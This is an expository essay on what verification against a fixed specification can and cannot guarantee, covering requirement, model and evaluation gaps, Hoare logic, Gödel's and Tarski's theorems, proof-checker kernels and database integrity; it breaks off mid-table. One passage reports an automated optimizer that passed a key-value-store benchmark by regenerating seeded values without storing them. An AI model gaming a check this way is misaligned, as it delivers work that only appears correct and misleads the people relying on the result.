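# Integrity and truth: what verification against a fixed specification can and cannot guarantee

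## What a verifier checks and what it leaves unchecked

To verify something is to check it against written criteria. For example, an engineer verifies a circuit against a design document, and a referee or a computer verifies a proof against the rules of a logic. The thing being checked is the *artifact*, which may be a program, a circuit, a proof, a database, a report or a signed file. The *specification* is the fixed, written set of criteria for the artifact, along with any assumptions its writers stated. The *verifier* is whatever determines whether the artifact meets the specification, such as a piece of software, a laboratory procedure or a person with a checklist. An artifact has *integrity* relative to a particular specification if it meets that specification.

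People usually want integrity because they want the program to do its job and the report to be right about its subject. *Truth* here means, broadly, that what the artifact says or does is right about the world or the intended subject, whatever the specification contains. A passing verdict concerns integrity, and how much anyone can infer from it about truth depends on several relations that the verifier never examines.

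Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper on software written by AI agents, set out these relations in a notation that works for other artifacts too. A developer revises an implementation $P$ until an evaluator $E$ accepts it against requirements $R$ under an environment model $M$:

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}.$$

The *environment model* is the set of assumptions about the world that the check relies on, such as what inputs will arrive, how the hardware behaves, and which services respond. Some of these assumptions are written down, and together with $R$ they make up the specification. Others are implicit in how the verifier works. The formula omits two important things: *intent*, which is what the people responsible actually want, and the world itself, including conditions nobody has thought of. Intent has no authoritative written form, because once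 someone writes part of it down, that text becomes part of $R$. The check covers whether the artifact satisfies the specification, but not whether the specification matches the intent or whether the environment model matches the world.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

Everyday language blurs these relations, especially through the word "consistent". A diary might list a dentist's appointment on Tuesday at 9:00 and a meeting at 11:00. It is consistent in the sense of being free of contradiction if no two entries require its owner to be in different places at once, which one can check by comparing only the entries. It is consistent with a specification if, say, the office requires a date, a time and a name for every entry and every entry has them. It is consistent with the facts if the dentist expects the patient on Tuesday.

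A tidy, contradiction-free diary can have the wrong day for the dentist. A diary in private shorthand can have every day right and break all the office's rules. Specifications can also contradict themselves. Krentsel and colleagues mention a strict limit on response time that conflicts with a demand to encrypt every request, with no indication of which takes priority. If no program can satisfy both, no program passes, however useful it might be. (Logicians reserve "consistent" for freedom from contradiction, and even in a formal theory that is a weaker property than truth.)

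### Verification and validation

Engineers call a check against a specification *verification* and use *validation* for a check that goes beyond it. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, takes its definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international standard for quality-management terms: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". In Electropedia's *validation* (2024), the evidence must instead concern "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced the 2015 edition and modified some of its definitions, so the wording quoted here is from the older edition.

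Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, is usually cited for a short version of the distinction between verification and validation. A textbook passage, GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, gives his questions as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk at a systems-engineering symposium, described verification as establishing "the truth of correspondence between a product/system and its specification". That correspondence can be true even if the specification is bad, as when a building exactly matches a bad drawing.

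The line between verification and validation is less firm than the slogans suggest. Both ISO definitions contain the word "requirements". Once an engineer writes down the requirements for the intended use and checks the product against them, the work is in form another verification, against a longer specification that may not capture what people want either. According to a note in Electropedia, validation may also use simulated conditions, and a simulation is an environment model. Validation remains distinct when it brings the product into contact with something nobody has written down, such as a user who tries it and objects, or the site where it has to run.

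### One sorting routine, four checks

Suppose a programmer writes a specification for a routine that sorts lists, and it requires only that no item in the output be greater than the item after it. A routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list passes this check, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to be out of order. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, which means that the artifact meets the condition only because nothing falls under it. The verifier checked the specification correctly, but the programmer left out the requirement that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

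The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements and the intent. Krentsel and colleagues report a real case. They had an automated optimizer speed up a key-value store, a database that files each value under a name and returns it on request. The optimizer produced a version that had about six times the throughput but did not store the values at all. The benchmark generated its values from a seed, so the program kept the seed and regenerated the values when the benchmark requested them. The researchers admit that their requirements never said the store must keep whatever the client supplied, which few people would think to state.

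For the sorting routine the repair is a second clause: the output is a rearrangement of the input. With $x$ for the input list and $y$ for the output, the specification becomes

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{count}(v, y) = \text{count}(v, x) \text{ for every value } v.$$

An empty output now fails unless the input was empty, and a routine that drops duplicates also fails. For a list of plain numbers, exactly one output satisfies both clauses, so a routine that meets them must return the correct list if it returns anything.

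The routine might never return anything, because neither clause requires it to finish and a routine that runs forever never produces a wrong output. If the items are appointments, two at the same hour may come out in either order, although the user may want the one booked earlier to come first. Krentsel and colleagues trace requirement gaps to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. These gaps are omissions, but "in order" is also still ambiguous, because 9 comes before 10 when sorted as a number and after it when sorted as text.

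Suppose the programmer has now proved that the routine meets the full specification, and she uses it to sort a day's appointments by start time. Her calendar should hold every time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). On a day in July, it lists a dentist's appointment at 12:00 and a call with a New York office at 10:00. But whoever entered the call copied "10:00" from an invitation in New York time, which is four hours behind UTC in July, so the call actually starts at 14:00 UTC. The routine puts the call before the dentist's appointment. This output meets the specification, because it is a rearrangement of the input in order of the recorded times, but the two appointments are in the wrong order.

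The difference between the environment model and the real world is the *model gap*. Here the model included the assumption that all the recorded times were in one time zone. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Klyne, 2002), a technical specification for timestamps, states that sorting timestamps as text puts them in time order if they share a time zone, express it in the same way and have the same number of digits for fractions of a second. The assumption about time zones can sometimes fail without affecting the order. If every appointment had been four hours off, all the times would be wrong but the order would still be right, because adding four hours to every time changes no comparison. The sort goes wrong only when some entries are right and others are wrong.

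An assumption can also hold at the time of the check and fail later. Klyne recommends UTC partly because local daylight-saving rules are convoluted and can change with local law at unpredictable times. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with less memory and it crashes. The original acceptance need not have been an error, since the conditions changed afterward.

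Adding a requirement would not fix the time-zone mistake. The specification could say that the user's appointments must be listed in the order in which they happen, but the routine receives the digits 10:00 and the label UTC, and no routine can work out from those that the label is wrong. Somebody has to compare the entry with the invitation. Similarly, correct timestamps would not rule out the empty list. Krentsel and colleagues use this kind of test to separate the two gaps. Making the benchmark values less predictable would not have put the missing storage requirement into the specification of the key-value store, nor would adding the requirement have made the values less predictable.

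The last kind of failure is in the verifier itself. Suppose the timestamps and the specification are fine, but the checker, which compares each item with the next, has a bug that makes it stop one pair early. Given 9:00, 11:00, 15:00, 13:00, it compares 9:00 with 11:00 and 11:00 with 15:00, skips the final pair and accepts an unsorted list. This is the *evaluation gap*, in which the verifier accepts an artifact that violates the specification. A correct checker can leave the same gap if it checks only some of the runs. Testing a thousand lists covers only those lists, and a list of just ten 64-bit timestamps can take $2^{640}$ forms.

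### Soundness and the trusted base

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an artifact that violates the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to be sound and still accept useful artifacts, and for programs the main method is formal proof. The university lecture *What is verification?* contrasts proof with testing, which has improved software in practice but gives no guarantee about the bugs that remain. A proof covers all inputs and all executions, subject to some assumptions. According to Krentsel and colleagues, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap for fixed requirements and a fixed model.

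A verifier closes the evaluation gap only if its *trusted base* works correctly. The trusted base is everything the verdict depends on, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. Proofs about programs contain far more detail than most mathematical proofs, so a person can easily overlook a case. The students in the lecture therefore write their proofs on a computer, and a program checks every step. This is meant to avoid replacing the question "is my program correct?" with the question "is my proof correct?" Much of the trust moves from the person who wrote the proof to the program that checks it. If that program has an error of the kind described above, the evaluation gap is open again.

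A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Its faults can fall under either the evaluation gap or the model gap, depending on what the specification covers. If the specification covers the machine instructions but the proof covers only the source code, a faulty compiler opens an evaluation gap. If the specification covers only the source code, the same fault belongs to the model gap, and Krentsel and colleagues do list the mapping from source code to deployed behaviour among the assumptions of the environment model. Somebody has to check the compiler or trust it in either case, which matters more than how the fault is classified.

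No proof of this kind addresses the requirement gap or the model gap, and in an open, changing world nobody can in general certify that those gaps are closed. Small, bounded problems are an exception. Krentsel and colleagues describe an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255. If it only has to output $(x + y) \bmod 256$ under fixed Boolean rules, the requirement expresses the intent exactly and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both gaps close for that property. Verifying how hot the circuit gets would require a new requirement and a new model, which could have gaps of their own.

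### "Correct" is a relation with two terms

A program is correct only relative to a specification, though people call programs "correct" without naming one. Peter Ladkin made this point on a system safety mailing list, where he called correctness "(at least) a binary predicate". His example was the specification "P or not P", where P is any proposition. Every program meets it, and the proof takes a couple of lines. Graydon (2014) quotes and answers this example in *Scalability of Formal Methods*. Ladkin was disputing the claim that nobody can ever prove a program correct. But his example also shows that if readers know only that a program was "verified", and not against which specification, they cannot tell a strong result from an empty one.

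Ladkin's "at least" allows for a third term, the environment model. Two terms are enough when the specification includes all the assumptions, but in practice it seldom does. Graydon replied that he wanted to know "what my software will cause real chips to do in the real world", whereas a proof concerns what the software means under idealised rules. He thought such proofs useful, provided that somebody supplies the remaining evidence through observation, which for him meant testing.

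*What is verification?* gives the example of FastExp, a function that computes $b$ to the power $n$ by a quick method. Its formal specification is that it returns the same value as SlowExp, a simple function that multiplies by $b$ repeatedly. The lecture claims only that a proof of this shows that using FastExp is as good as using SlowExp. On a 64-bit machine, whole numbers in the programming language Go wrap around once they pass about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$, so both functions return 7,766,279,631,452,241,920 for 10 to the power 20. FastExp is therefore correct with respect to SlowExp but incorrect with respect to the comment above its code, which describes the result as $b$ to the power $n$.

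A failing verdict, like a passing one, is meaningful only relative to its specification. During the development of the video game StarCraft, units carrying minerals kept jamming against one another, so the developers let these units ignore collisions. The lecture presents this as a change of specification to get around a difficult implementation. The finished game fails against the old rule, but players presumably preferred it that way.

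### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on how wide these gaps are and how people interpret them. A theorem of logic holds for every system that satisfies its premises and can show that a guarantee is impossible, but it gives no failure rate for any real verifier. Philosophical argument can clarify what "proved correct" could mean and where a proof must be supplemented by observation. Engineers also write structured arguments to connect a specification to the world, and these are only as good as the evidence for each step.

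A report on a single failure shows that a gap can occur in practice, and often how. It cannot show how common such failures are, because people rarely write reports on systems that worked. Experiments and audits can count faults, but only those that the researchers' methods could detect in the programs, specifications and tests they examined. Mathematics is useful for studying verifiers because the physical world plays so small a part in it, which leaves the question of whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Surveys can measure what readers think a certificate promises, and their answers can then be compared with its stated scope.

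## What logic proves about consistency, proof and truth

A mislabelled time zone or a driver update can let a false claim pass verification. Pure arithmetic has no such complications, but a proof checker that works perfectly can still certify a false statement about whole numbers. Logicians know exactly how this can happen.

### Theories, proofs and models

A *formal theory* consists of a precisely defined language, some starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A *proof* is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory *proves* a statement if some proof ends with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules, so a computer can check a proof by its form alone.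 Here the proof is the artifact, and the axioms and rules are the specification.

The usual example is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it.

A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are the *intended model* of PA, the one people working in PA have in mind. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if it proves only statements that are true in the intended model. Soundness has a different meaning for verifiers, and a proof checker for an unsound theory is still a sound verifier if it accepts only genuine proofs.

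Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but not every consistent theory is sound. A theory whose only axiom is $1+1=3$ is consistent, since it has no other axiom to contradict this one. Adding correct axioms may not expose a false one, because a theory can contain all of PA and still be consistent and false.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

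Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. "PA is consistent" becomes the statement that no number is the code of a proof of $0=1$ in PA, written $\text{Con}(PA)$. Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* (1931) implies that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove $\text{Con}(PA)$.

The argument uses a sentence $G$ that is true exactly if PA does not prove $G$, and PA proves this equivalence. If PA proved $G$, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore prove "not $G$", so PA would be inconsistent. So a consistent PA does not prove $G$. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if $\text{Con}(PA)$, then $G$". If PA also proved $\text{Con}(PA)$, it would prove $G$ and therefore be inconsistent.

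Now let $T$ be PA with one extra axiom, "PA is inconsistent":

$$T = PA + \neg\text{Con}(PA).$$

1. Suppose $T$ is inconsistent. Then PA and $\neg\text{Con}(PA)$ together lead to a contradiction.
2. PA alone can therefore refute $\neg\text{Con}(PA)$, which means that it proves $\text{Con}(PA)$.
3. If PA is consistent, the second theorem rules this out, so $T$ is consistent.
4. $T$ proves $\neg\text{Con}(PA)$, because that is one of its axioms. But if PA is consistent, no number is the code of a proof of $0=1$ in PA, so $\neg\text{Con}(PA)$ is false.

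The false statement is that a number with a certain property exists. For each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, $T$ proves that the number lacks the property, because PA can check any single case by calculation. $T$ also proves that some number has it. This does not lead to a contradiction, because a proof is finite and cannot go through infinitely many cases. A checker for $T$ that accepts the one-line proof of $\neg\text{Con}(PA)$ is working correctly.

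$T$ even proves that $T$ is inconsistent, since any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in $T$. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) points out that adding the true statement "$T$ is consistent" to $T$ produces a contradiction, while adding the false statement "$T$ is inconsistent" does not. Raatikainen, in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gave the same example of a false extension of PA and added that by Gödel's theorem PA proves neither $\text{Con}(PA)$ nor its negation. Koskensilta (2006), replying under the same title, corrected the claim about the negation, since consistency alone does not stop a theory from proving its own inconsistency.

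All of this assumes that PA is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. For anyone who does, Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, offered the same construction with Robinson's system Q, which has seven simple axioms and no induction. The argument then needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, which logicians generally treat as the standard for the most cautious mathematical reasoning.

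### Models that nobody intended

$T$ is false of the ordinary numbers but true of some other structure. In his doctoral dissertation, Gödel had proved the *completeness theorem*, which implies that every consistent first-order theory has a model, meaning a structure of which it is true. In a *first-order* theory, "for all" and "there is" apply to objects, such as numbers, and not to properties of those objects. PA and $T$ are both first-order.

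A model of $T$ contains the ordinary numbers, followed by extra elements larger than all of them. One of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "is the code of a proof of $0=1$", although no actual proof corresponds to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory to which Gödel's first theorem applies has unintended models. The theorem concerns consistent theories with a modest amount of arithmetic and implies that each leaves some statement undecided. For each such statement, the theory has one model in which it is true and another in which it is false.

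Unintended models also turn up in ordinary programming. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced the standard way of proving things about programs, lists nine axioms for integers, such as $x+y=y+x$. They hold for the infinite set of whole numbers and also for the finite sets that computers use, whatever the machine does when a result is too large. If 3 is the largest number the machine can represent, then $3+1$ may have no result, or be 3, or be 0, and all nine axioms are still true. A proof from these axioms therefore applies to all of these machines, but it cannot show what $3+1$ is.

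Hoare's remedy is to add an axiom that picks out one case, such as "the largest number plus one is 0", which excludes machines that behave differently. Adding axioms to PA can also exclude some unintended models, but never all of them, because any consistent extension whose axioms a machine can recognise is still incomplete. A stronger language that also covers properties of numbers can fix the whole numbers uniquely, but then no mechanically checkable set of rules derives everything that follows from the axioms and nothing else.

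Goguen (2006) argues in *Theorem Proving and Algebra* that users care primarily about truth in particular models, which may be actual software or hardware. He calls proof "a necessary nuisance" that people tolerate because they have no other effective way to demonstrate truth. If the rules of a logic preserve truth, a theorem is true in every model of the axioms. A user who cares about one machine still has to find out whether that machine is one of those models.

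### Why arithmetic cannot define its own truth

One might try to get around the difference between proof and truth by writing truth itself into the specification. That would take a formula $\text{True}(x)$ which picks out the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Writing $\ulcorner A \urcorner$ for the code number of a sentence $A$, the formula would have to satisfy

$$\text{True}(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \leftrightarrow A$$

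for every sentence $A$. Alfred Tarski's *undefinability theorem* rules out any such formula in the language of arithmetic. If there were one, Gödel's method would yield a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\neg\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$. Taking $L$ for $A$ would then make $\text{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$ equivalent to its own negation.

Provability in PA, unlike truth, can be defined in the language of arithmetic, because "some number is the code of a proof of this sentence in PA" is an ordinary formula of arithmetic. The sentences provable in PA therefore cannot be exactly the true ones, and the same goes for any other formal theory in that language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gödel first came to incompleteness in this way, and later removed the notion of truth from his proof because many philosophers around him distrusted it.

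Tarski's theorem also means that PA's own language has no single sentence for "everything PA proves is true". A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic, and set theory proves that PA is sound. But the language of set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences. The theorem rules out defining truth for such a language within the language itself, but it does not show that arithmetical truth is mysterious or unknowable.

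### Hoare triples and empty guarantees

Modern accounts of Hoare's method, such as Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, write the specification of a program $C$ as a *Hoare triple*:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}.$$

The triple means that if the *precondition* $P$ is true when the program $C$ starts, and $C$ terminates, then the *postcondition* $Q$ is true at the end. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call this *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* also requires $C$ to terminate. Under partial correctness, a triple can be true only because $C$ never terminates, which is useless to anyone running the program.

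Here is a program that never ends:

```
while true do
    x := x
```

The program "while true do $x := x$" meets every partial-correctness specification. Hoare's rule for loops requires an *invariant*, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. If the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop's own condition is false. Here "true" can serve as the invariant, since it holds whatever the loop does. The rule then gives the postcondition "true and not true". Another of Hoare's rules lets one replace a postcondition with anything that follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. One can therefore prove that the program meets the postcondition "$x=7$", or "the list is in order". The derivation is valid because partial correctness only rules out wrong results, and a loop that never ends produces no result.

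Hoare's own example has a case like this. His program divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0
while y <= r do (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
```

Hoare's example program divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. For $x=7$ and $y=2$, the remainder $r$ goes from 7 to 5, 3 and 1 while the quotient $q$ rises from 0 to 3, and the loop stops with $7 = 1 + 2\times 3$. The invariant is $x = r + y \times q$. Hoare proves in twelve lines that if the program terminates, this equation holds and $r$ is smaller than $y$. His precondition is "true", so the theorem also covers division by zero. With $y=0$, the program subtracts zero forever. No non-negative remainder is smaller than zero, so the postcondition cannot be met, but the theorem remains true because the program never finishes. Hoare knew that his rules did not establish termination, and he called the result a necessary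 but not sufficient condition for correctness.

Total correctness requires proving that the loop ends. Apt and Olderog trace the usual method to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. He proposed that the programmer name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. In the division program, $r$ serves a similar purpose because it falls by $y$ on each pass and cannot become negative. The proof works only if $y$ is greater than zero, so attempting it exposes the missing precondition.

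Total correctness does not help when the precondition is impossible. Suppose a bank's withdrawal program has the precondition that the amount is above 0 and no more than the limit, and that the limit is 0, because someone forgot to replace a placeholder. The postcondition is that the balance has fallen by exactly the amount. This program meets the specification:

```
balance := 0
paid := amount
```

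The program empties the account whatever the amount, yet it meets the specification, because the guarantee covers only amounts that are both above 0 and at most 0, and no such amount exists. The endless loop also meets this specification, even in the sense of total correctness. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is also why an empty database table meets any rule about its rows.

A contradictory axiom is worse, because it affects every program whose proof may use it. Suppose a verifier lets programmers state assumptions about a library function $f$ without proving them. One programmer writes that $f(n) > n$ for every $n$, and another writes that $f(n) \le 10$ for every $n$. Each looks harmless, but for $n=10$ they contradict each other. Now take the program

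```
x := 1
y := 2
```

with the postcondition $x=y$. Hoare's rule for assignments reduces the task to proving $1=2$. The first axiom gives $f(10) > 10$, from which "$f(10) > 10$ or $1=2$" follows. The second axiom rules out $f(10) > 10$, which leaves $1=2$. Any other statement could have taken the place of $1=2$, so every program now passes against every specification of this kind.

Experts can also choose contradictory axioms. Paulson (2017) recounts that Gottlob Frege set out to reduce mathematics to logic, but his work ended when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the idea that every property defines a set. Contradictory axioms have no model, so a theorem that holds in every model of them excludes nothing. An engineer can test for a contradiction by trying to prove $1=2$ with the verifier. If the proof succeeds, either the axioms are contradictory or the verifier is faulty. If it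 fails, the axioms may still be contradictory, because the search may have missed a proof.

A specification can also be too weak without being empty. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) consider a random-number generator whose specification requires only that it return a value between 0 and 1. A function that always returns the same value in that range meets it. This is a requirement gap, because the specification doesn't require randomness.

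### What no verifier can decide

Even if the specification is exactly what people want, the task remains of determining whether a software system $S$ satisfies a specification $H$, as Symons and Horner (2019) describe in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*. If $H$ requires the program to halt, this becomes the *halting problem*, and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs.

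Suppose some algorithm could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then one could write a program $D$ that takes the text of another program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts when given its own text. $D$ loops forever if the program halts and stops if it does not. Given its own text, $D$ halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

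*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every specification of what a program computes. If a property depends only on a program's results, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as being under a thousand lines long.

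The proof shows that any algorithm for deciding the property could also decide halting. Assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, apply the argument to the opposite property). Choose some program $B$ that has the property. To find out whether a program $A$ halts on input $w$, write a new program that first runs $A$ on $w$, ignores the result, and then behaves like $B$, and check whether this new program has the property. If $A$ halts on $w$, the new program computes the same thing as $B$, so it has the property. If $A$ never halts on $w$, the new program loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property.

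A practical verifier must eventually stop and give an answer, even if that answer is "don't know". If it accepted every good program and no bad one, treating "don't know" as a rejection would give the algorithm that Rice's theorem excludes. So a verifier that always stops and never accepts a bad program must fail to accept some good ones. For some properties, a verifier that may run forever can accept every good program and no bad one. For example, it can verify that a program halts on a particular input by running it and accepting once it stops. But if the program never halts, the verifier never gives an answer.

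This does not make any particular program unverifiable. If the verifier rejects a correct program, the programmer can rewrite it in a simpler form or supply the missing step, often a loop invariant. Symons and Horner go further and argue that no software that has to implement arithmetic "can be completely verified". They mean verified by a general method that runs automatically, finishes in finite time and needs no human inspiration, and their pessimism about such a method is justified. The claim does not apply to individual programs, since Hoare's division program does arithmetic and has a twelve-line proof.

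Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle go through all their states. There are usually far too many states to do this, and even a short program can have too many possible paths to check. Symons and Horner calculate that a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has $2^{100}$ paths, or about $10^{30}$.

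### Who checks the checker?

The proof checker is part of the trusted base. A second verifier could check it, but the second would need checking too. Engineers cannot end this regress by proof alone, so they try to keep the trusted base small.

The usual approach comes from Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, a system for constructing proofs on a computer with the help of users' own code. Only a small *kernel* of the system's code can create an object of the type "theorem". Everything else, including the users' automation, must call the kernel to apply each rule. According to Paulson, faulty user code may fail to find a proof but can never make the system declare an invalid theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, a later system of the same family, is 200 lines long, according to Boldo and colleagues.

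An error in the kernel, however, can make a false statement provable. One kernel rule takes the theorems $\phi$ and $\psi$ and produces the theorem "$\phi$ and $\psi$". If either theorem depends on a temporary assumption, the result must keep that assumption. Suppose the code drops the second theorem's assumptions by mistake. A user can prove $0=0$ with no assumption, and "$n$ is even" on the assumption that $n$ is even. The faulty rule would combine them into "$0=0$ and $n$ is even" with no assumption, which implies that every number is even. Kernel errors have also occurred in practice, for example in the proof checker Lean.

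A second checker, written independently, reduces this risk, because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. But it needs a complete proof to check, and Edinburgh LCF did not store its proofs, partly because those of Milner's earlier system had taken up too much memory. Proofs can still take a lot of storage; Paulson mentions a computer-generated one of 200 terabytes. A second checker also doesn't protect against a fault in the logic that both checkers use. If the axioms are contradictory, two perfect checkers will both accept a proof of $1=2$.

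In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack asks how a reader could come to believe a theorem from someone else's formal proof, which may be far too long to read. He separates whether the text is a correct derivation in the stated logic from what the final formula means. A sceptical reader can check the derivation with a simple checker that they understand and trust, but they have to read the formula and its definitions themselves to know what it means. Pollack accepts that the reader also depends on knowledge about the physical world, because they have to believe that a machine ran the checker properly.

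Engineers can write a checker for a logic $F$ and prove in $F$ that the checker accepts a text only if it is a genuine proof in $F$. This is useful because writing such a proof forces somebody to examine every rule in the code, and an accidental bug will probably show up as a step that fails. But a verifier does not end the regress by proving itself correct, because the proof is weaker evidence if only that verifier has checked it, since the bug might be what lets the proof through.

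Even a flawless proof of this kind shows only that the program implements $F$, not that what $F$ proves is true. For that, one would want $F$ to prove, for every statement $A$, that if $F$ proves $A$ then $A$ holds. *Löb's theorem* (1955) implies that a consistent $F$ with enough arithmetic cannot do this, because it proves "if $F$ proves $A$, then $A$" only for statements $A$ that it already proves. An inconsistent $F$ would prove all of these guarantees, because it proves every statement, so proving them would not be evidence that $F$ is sound.

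Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent by working in a different theory, which uses a principle of induction that PA itself cannot prove. His proof is a reason to trust PA only for readers who accept that principle.

Hoare expected that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the circuits correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results. Boldo and colleagues note that electromagnetic interference can flip a bit while the program runs or while a computer checks the proof.

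## Data integrity in databases and signed records

A flipped bit can damage a stored record as easily as a running program, and "data integrity" often means protection against such damage. Security researchers and database designers also use the term more broadly to mean that records obey stated rules. The records usually describe something outside the computer, such as money, goods or employees, and they can obey every rule and still describe it wrongly.

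### Clark and Wilson's two kinds of consistency

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policies. Military policy was mostly about keeping secrets. The greater risk to a company is that someone will alter its accounts, through fraud or by mistake, and that person is often an employee authorized to use the system. According to *Commercial Security*, a textbook account, Clark and Wilson intended their ideas as the basis for commercial criteria similar to the Orange Book, which the American military used to evaluate computer systems. Their paper led to a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* says the meeting laid a foundation for a model of information integrity.

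In Clark and Wilson's model, *constrained data items* are the records whose integrity matters, such as account balances and stock levels. All other data is unconstrained, including anything a user types. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that the constrained items meet the company's rules at the moment it runs. Only approved programs may change these items, and each must carry out a *well-formed transaction*, which takes any state that meets the rules to another that does. In double-entry bookkeeping, the standard example, a clerk who records 500 leaving the cash account must also record 500 in another account, so the books still balance.

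If a verification procedure finds on Monday that the records satisfy the integrity rules, and every later change is a well-formed transaction, then the records still satisfy the rules on Friday. Hoare's loop invariants use the same reasoning. Someone has to establish that each program preserves the rules, and Clark and Wilson gave this job, *certification*, to people. The computer handles enforcement by letting only certified programs change the constrained items and letting each user run only certain programs. A person who certifies a program may not run it.

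Integrity checks secure *internal consistency*, in which the records agree with the rules and with one another. They do not guarantee *external consistency*, which is agreement between the records and the things they describe. Suppose a warehouse starts the week with 100 boxes, and its rule is that stock must equal opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments. A lorry brings 38 boxes, but the clerk enters 40, the figure on the delivery note. The warehouse then ships 30 boxes. The books show 100 + 40 − 30 = 110, which satisfies the rule, but there are 108 boxes on the shelves.

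A computer alone cannot tell whether a stock list matches the goods on the shelves. *Commercial Security* explains that a stock list or ledger represents something physical, so people can check it by counting the goods or the money. Financial audits rely on outside checks of this kind. A count can show that two boxes are missing but not why, since a short delivery, a theft and an old typing error would all look the same. People must also actually count the items, because an employee who copies the number from the screen onto the counting sheet is only comparing the record with itself.

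Clark and Wilson's other safeguard was *separation of duties*. When the company buys something, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth approves payment only if the three records agree. If the receiving clerk had counted the 38 boxes, the count would not have matched the 40 on the order, and the payment would have stopped. The method fails if the employees conspire, or if one copies another's figure instead of checking. To make the receiving clerk count, some firms leave the quantity off the clerk's copy of the order. The system can require four different accounts to make the four entries, but it can't verify that four people did the checking.

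### Date's argument that a database cannot enforce truth

A relational database stores data in tables, and *A Survey of The Relational Model* (Date and Darwen, 2014) treats each row as a statement. In its table of suppliers, the row "S1, Smith, 20, London" means that supplier S1 is under contract, is named Smith, has status 20, and is in London. By convention, users take every such statement to be true. Under the *closed-world assumption*, they also take a statement to be false if its row could plausibly appear but doesn't. A table can therefore mislead by omission. If supplier S6 is under contract but nobody has entered it, users will conclude that it is not under contract.

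An *integrity constraint* is a condition that the data must satisfy, for example that every status is between 1 and 100, or that every shipment comes from a supplier on the list. The system must refuse any update that would break a constraint, a requirement that Date and Darwen call the Golden Rule. *More on Consistency* (Date, 2019) defines a consistent database as one that conforms to all stated constraints, so any database is consistent if no constraints are stated.

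In *Constraints and Predicates*, a chapter of his book on SQL (the standard database language), Date supposes that a user adds a row to record that supplier S6 is under contract, is named Lopez, has status 30 and is in Madrid. The system cannot interpret "under contract", and even if it could, it could not tell whether the user is right about Lopez. It can only check that the new row violates no constraint. The database company Teradata quotes the resulting maxim in its documentation that a database can enforce only consistency, not truth.

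Salaries make a convenient example. Suppose a company requires every salary to be between 20,000 and 200,000, which in SQL is `CHECK (salary BETWEEN 20000 AND 200000)`. A clerk enters four salaries from the employees' contracts:

| Employee | Salary in contract | Salary entered | Response of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 52,000 | 52,000 | accepts |
| Ben | 48,000 | 480,000 | rejects |
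| Carla | 52,000 | 25,000 | accepts |
| Dev | 210,000 | 210,000 | rejects |

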